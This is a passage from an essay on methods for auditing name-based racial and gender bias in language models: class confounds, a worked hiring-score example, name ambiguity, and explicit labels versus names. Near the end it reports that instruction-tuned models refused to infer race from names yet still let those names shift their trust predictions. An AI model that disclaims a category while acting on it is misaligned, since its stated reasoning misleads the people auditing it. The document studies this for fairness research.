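Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further, claiming that perceiving someone's race often partly consists of perceiving other things about them, so there may be no separate perception of race for an experiment to isolate. If beliefs about class are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who removes them is no longer measuring the full effect of that perception. The researcher might still have a good reason to remove them, but that reason would have to come from a view about which differences an employer may fairly consider. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers should state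 and defend that view, because they cannot derive it from statistics.

For example, suppose an employer rejects women because he expects them to take time off for children. A researcher could tell him that none of the applicants plans to have children, find that he now treats men and women alike, and report that gender has no effect. Most people would still say that he discriminates against women. His expectation about children is a large part of how he treats someone as a woman.

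This is a strong objection to calling the gap that remains after matching "the effect of race", but testers can still measure class separately. Sen and Wasow recommend something similar. One of their two designs shows people a racial cue, and the other varies a single element, such as skin tone, within one racial group. Testers can also treat some things that accompany race as ordinary confounds. The number of tokens in a name is not part of any sensible account of what it means to be Black, and the age that a name suggests depends largely on fashion. But testers need to explain why they do or do not treat class, religion and expected childcare as confounds.

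### One audit with two sets of names

Suppose a company audits a model that scores job applicants out of 100. The tester puts different names on the same résumés and finds these average scores:

| | Name suggests working class | Name suggests middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | 62 | 66 |
| White name | 64 | 68 |

In the company's real applicant pool, 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants have names that suggest the working class.

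A tester who wants to hold class constant will choose equal numbers of names from each of the four combinations of race and class. Black names then average 64 and white names 66, so the tester can conclude that the model scores Black names an average of 2 points lower than white names *that suggest the same class*.

A tester who regards class as part of race will draw names in the proportions found among the applicants. Black names then average 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 66 = 63.6, and white names average 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 68 = 67.2. The tester can conclude that the model scores names typical of the company's Black applicants 3.6 points lower than names typical of its white applicants.

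The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. But the tester with the matched names should not say that race accounts for only 2 of the 3.6 points, since that assumes class is not part of race. The tester with typical names should not say that a Black applicant will score 3.6 points lower than a white applicant when both have middle-class names.

The choice matters most when the matched gap is zero. If the Black names had also scored 64 and 68, the matched set would show no difference, but the typical names would still differ by 1.6 points. The company could truthfully say that its model treats Black and white names of the same class alike, even though its Black applicants would still get lower scores on average. A tester with enough names in all four cells can report both figures by weighting the same results in two ways.

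Names that are common within a group may only weakly signal membership in it. In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) calculated the most common surnames within each American racial group. For Black Americans, these were Williams, Johnson and Smith, but only 48%, 35% and 23% of people with those surnames are Black. In the slides' data, the share for Washington is 90%. A test using distinctive names measures how a model responds when a name clearly signals that someone is Black. It will probably overstate the disadvantage of Black applicants as a whole, because many have names that are weak signals of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, for this reason, their results do not represent the average African American.

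### Names as stand-ins for identity

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object more generally to using names as a substitute for people's identities. Parents usually choose a name before the child has much of an identity to express. A name's associations also vary by country. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, and Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class. Some people change their names, and many names, such as Alex, suggest no particular gender in the United States.

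Programs that infer race or gender from names can therefore be badly wrong. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared the guesses of several such programs with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% across programs. The programs that infer race misclassified 55% to 75% of Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African authors, but fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, and Korean authors. Misclassification can also harm people directly, for example by misgendering transgender people.

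Dropping the ambiguous names does not solve the problem, because it changes who is in the sample. A gender test that uses only clearly gendered names leaves out people with neutral names. In one survey, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had chosen a neutral one.

These criticisms apply much more strongly to some uses of names than others. Gautam and colleagues accept research on what a model associates with the name Madeleine, or on whether it links the name Marius with being male. They call it only "marginally acceptable" to draw broader conclusions about gender bias from invented people, because doing so reinforces the idea that names reveal identity. They reject inferring real people's identities from names alone.

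The award test and the hiring audit with invented applicants are in the middle category. Neither involves guessing a real person's identity, so the error rates do not apply to them directly. The danger is that the tester will treat recognisable names as representative of everyone in a group.

The simplest option is to claim only an effect of names. "The model scored résumés with these 40 names lower than résumés with those 40" is true whatever the names signal. The tester can also report how people perceived the names, as long as they don't present those perceptions as facts about everyone in the group.

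### Using several kinds of cue

A tester can support a stronger claim by signalling the same category in different ways, for example with a name in one version of a résumé, membership of a Black student society in another and a statement of the applicant's race in a third. If all three lower the score, the cause is unlikely to be a peculiarity of names, such as their frequency. But each cue has its own associations. Bertrand and Mullainathan decided against using membership of minority organisations because they thought it might, even more than a name, convey things other than race.

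Several cues can also share a confound. If a name, a student society and a neighbourhood all suggest a poorer background, getting the same result with each does not rule out that the model is responding to class. The tester can vary class separately by adding information about the applicant's parents or school, so that each racial cue appears with signs of a poor background in some cases and a wealthy one in others.

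When the reader sees each cue can also matter. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* points out that people see a sender's name before they open an email, but learn what the message says only if they open it. Someone who deletes unopened emails from people with Black names won't learn from the message that a sender is wealthy. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that employers may likewise stop reading a résumé when they see a Black name. This is less of a problem with a language model, which normally receives the entire résumé before it answers. The problem could return in a hiring system where one program discards applications and another scores the rest.

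### Stating the category explicitly

An explicit label, such as "the applicant is a Black woman", removes uncertainty about whether the model recognises the intended group. It also lets the tester state the applicant's age or class without searching for a name that suggests it. Labels also avoid differences between names, such as how they are tokenised, that would remain after matching on class. In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, among names with the same length and number of bearers, the odds of being a single token in at least one model were less than half as high for Black names as for white names.

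Explicit labels do not guarantee information equivalence. Labeling a country a "democracy" changed people's beliefs about its religion and wealth. A label can also have unrelated meanings, which may be one reason the word "black" produced stronger associations than African names in Bai and colleagues' tests.

The more serious problem with labels in tests of language models is that they make the purpose of the test obvious. Developers train models not to express prejudice, so a question that mentions race may elicit the trained answer. Few résumés state the applicant's race, so that answer may reveal little about how a model treats real applications.

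Wei and colleagues had a related problem when they checked their names. They wanted to ask several models whether a person such as "Ms. Johnson" was African American, but the versions trained to follow instructions refused to infer race from a name. The researchers had to choose the names using the base versions, which lacked that training. They then had the models predict how much money one person would entrust to another, identifying both only by a title and a surname. The names still affected the predictions of the models that had refused to infer race from them. This shows that a model can refuse to name a category and still respond to it, although these models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

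The same check showed that it can be hard to vary one category at a time. The model Phi-2 identified "Mr. Bean" as white but not "Ms. Bean", perhaps because Mr. Bean is a famous comic character. Changing the title was supposed to change only gender, but it also changed the race the model inferred.

A tester can learn more by using both names and labels on the same résumés. If both produce a similar gap, peculiarities of the names are an unlikely explanation. If only the names produce a gap, the label may have prompted a trained answer, or the names may differ in something besides race. The tester can then compare Black and white names closely matched on class, frequency and number of tokens. If the gap remains, a trained answer to the label becomes more likely. If it disappears, that suggests the original names differed in more than race.
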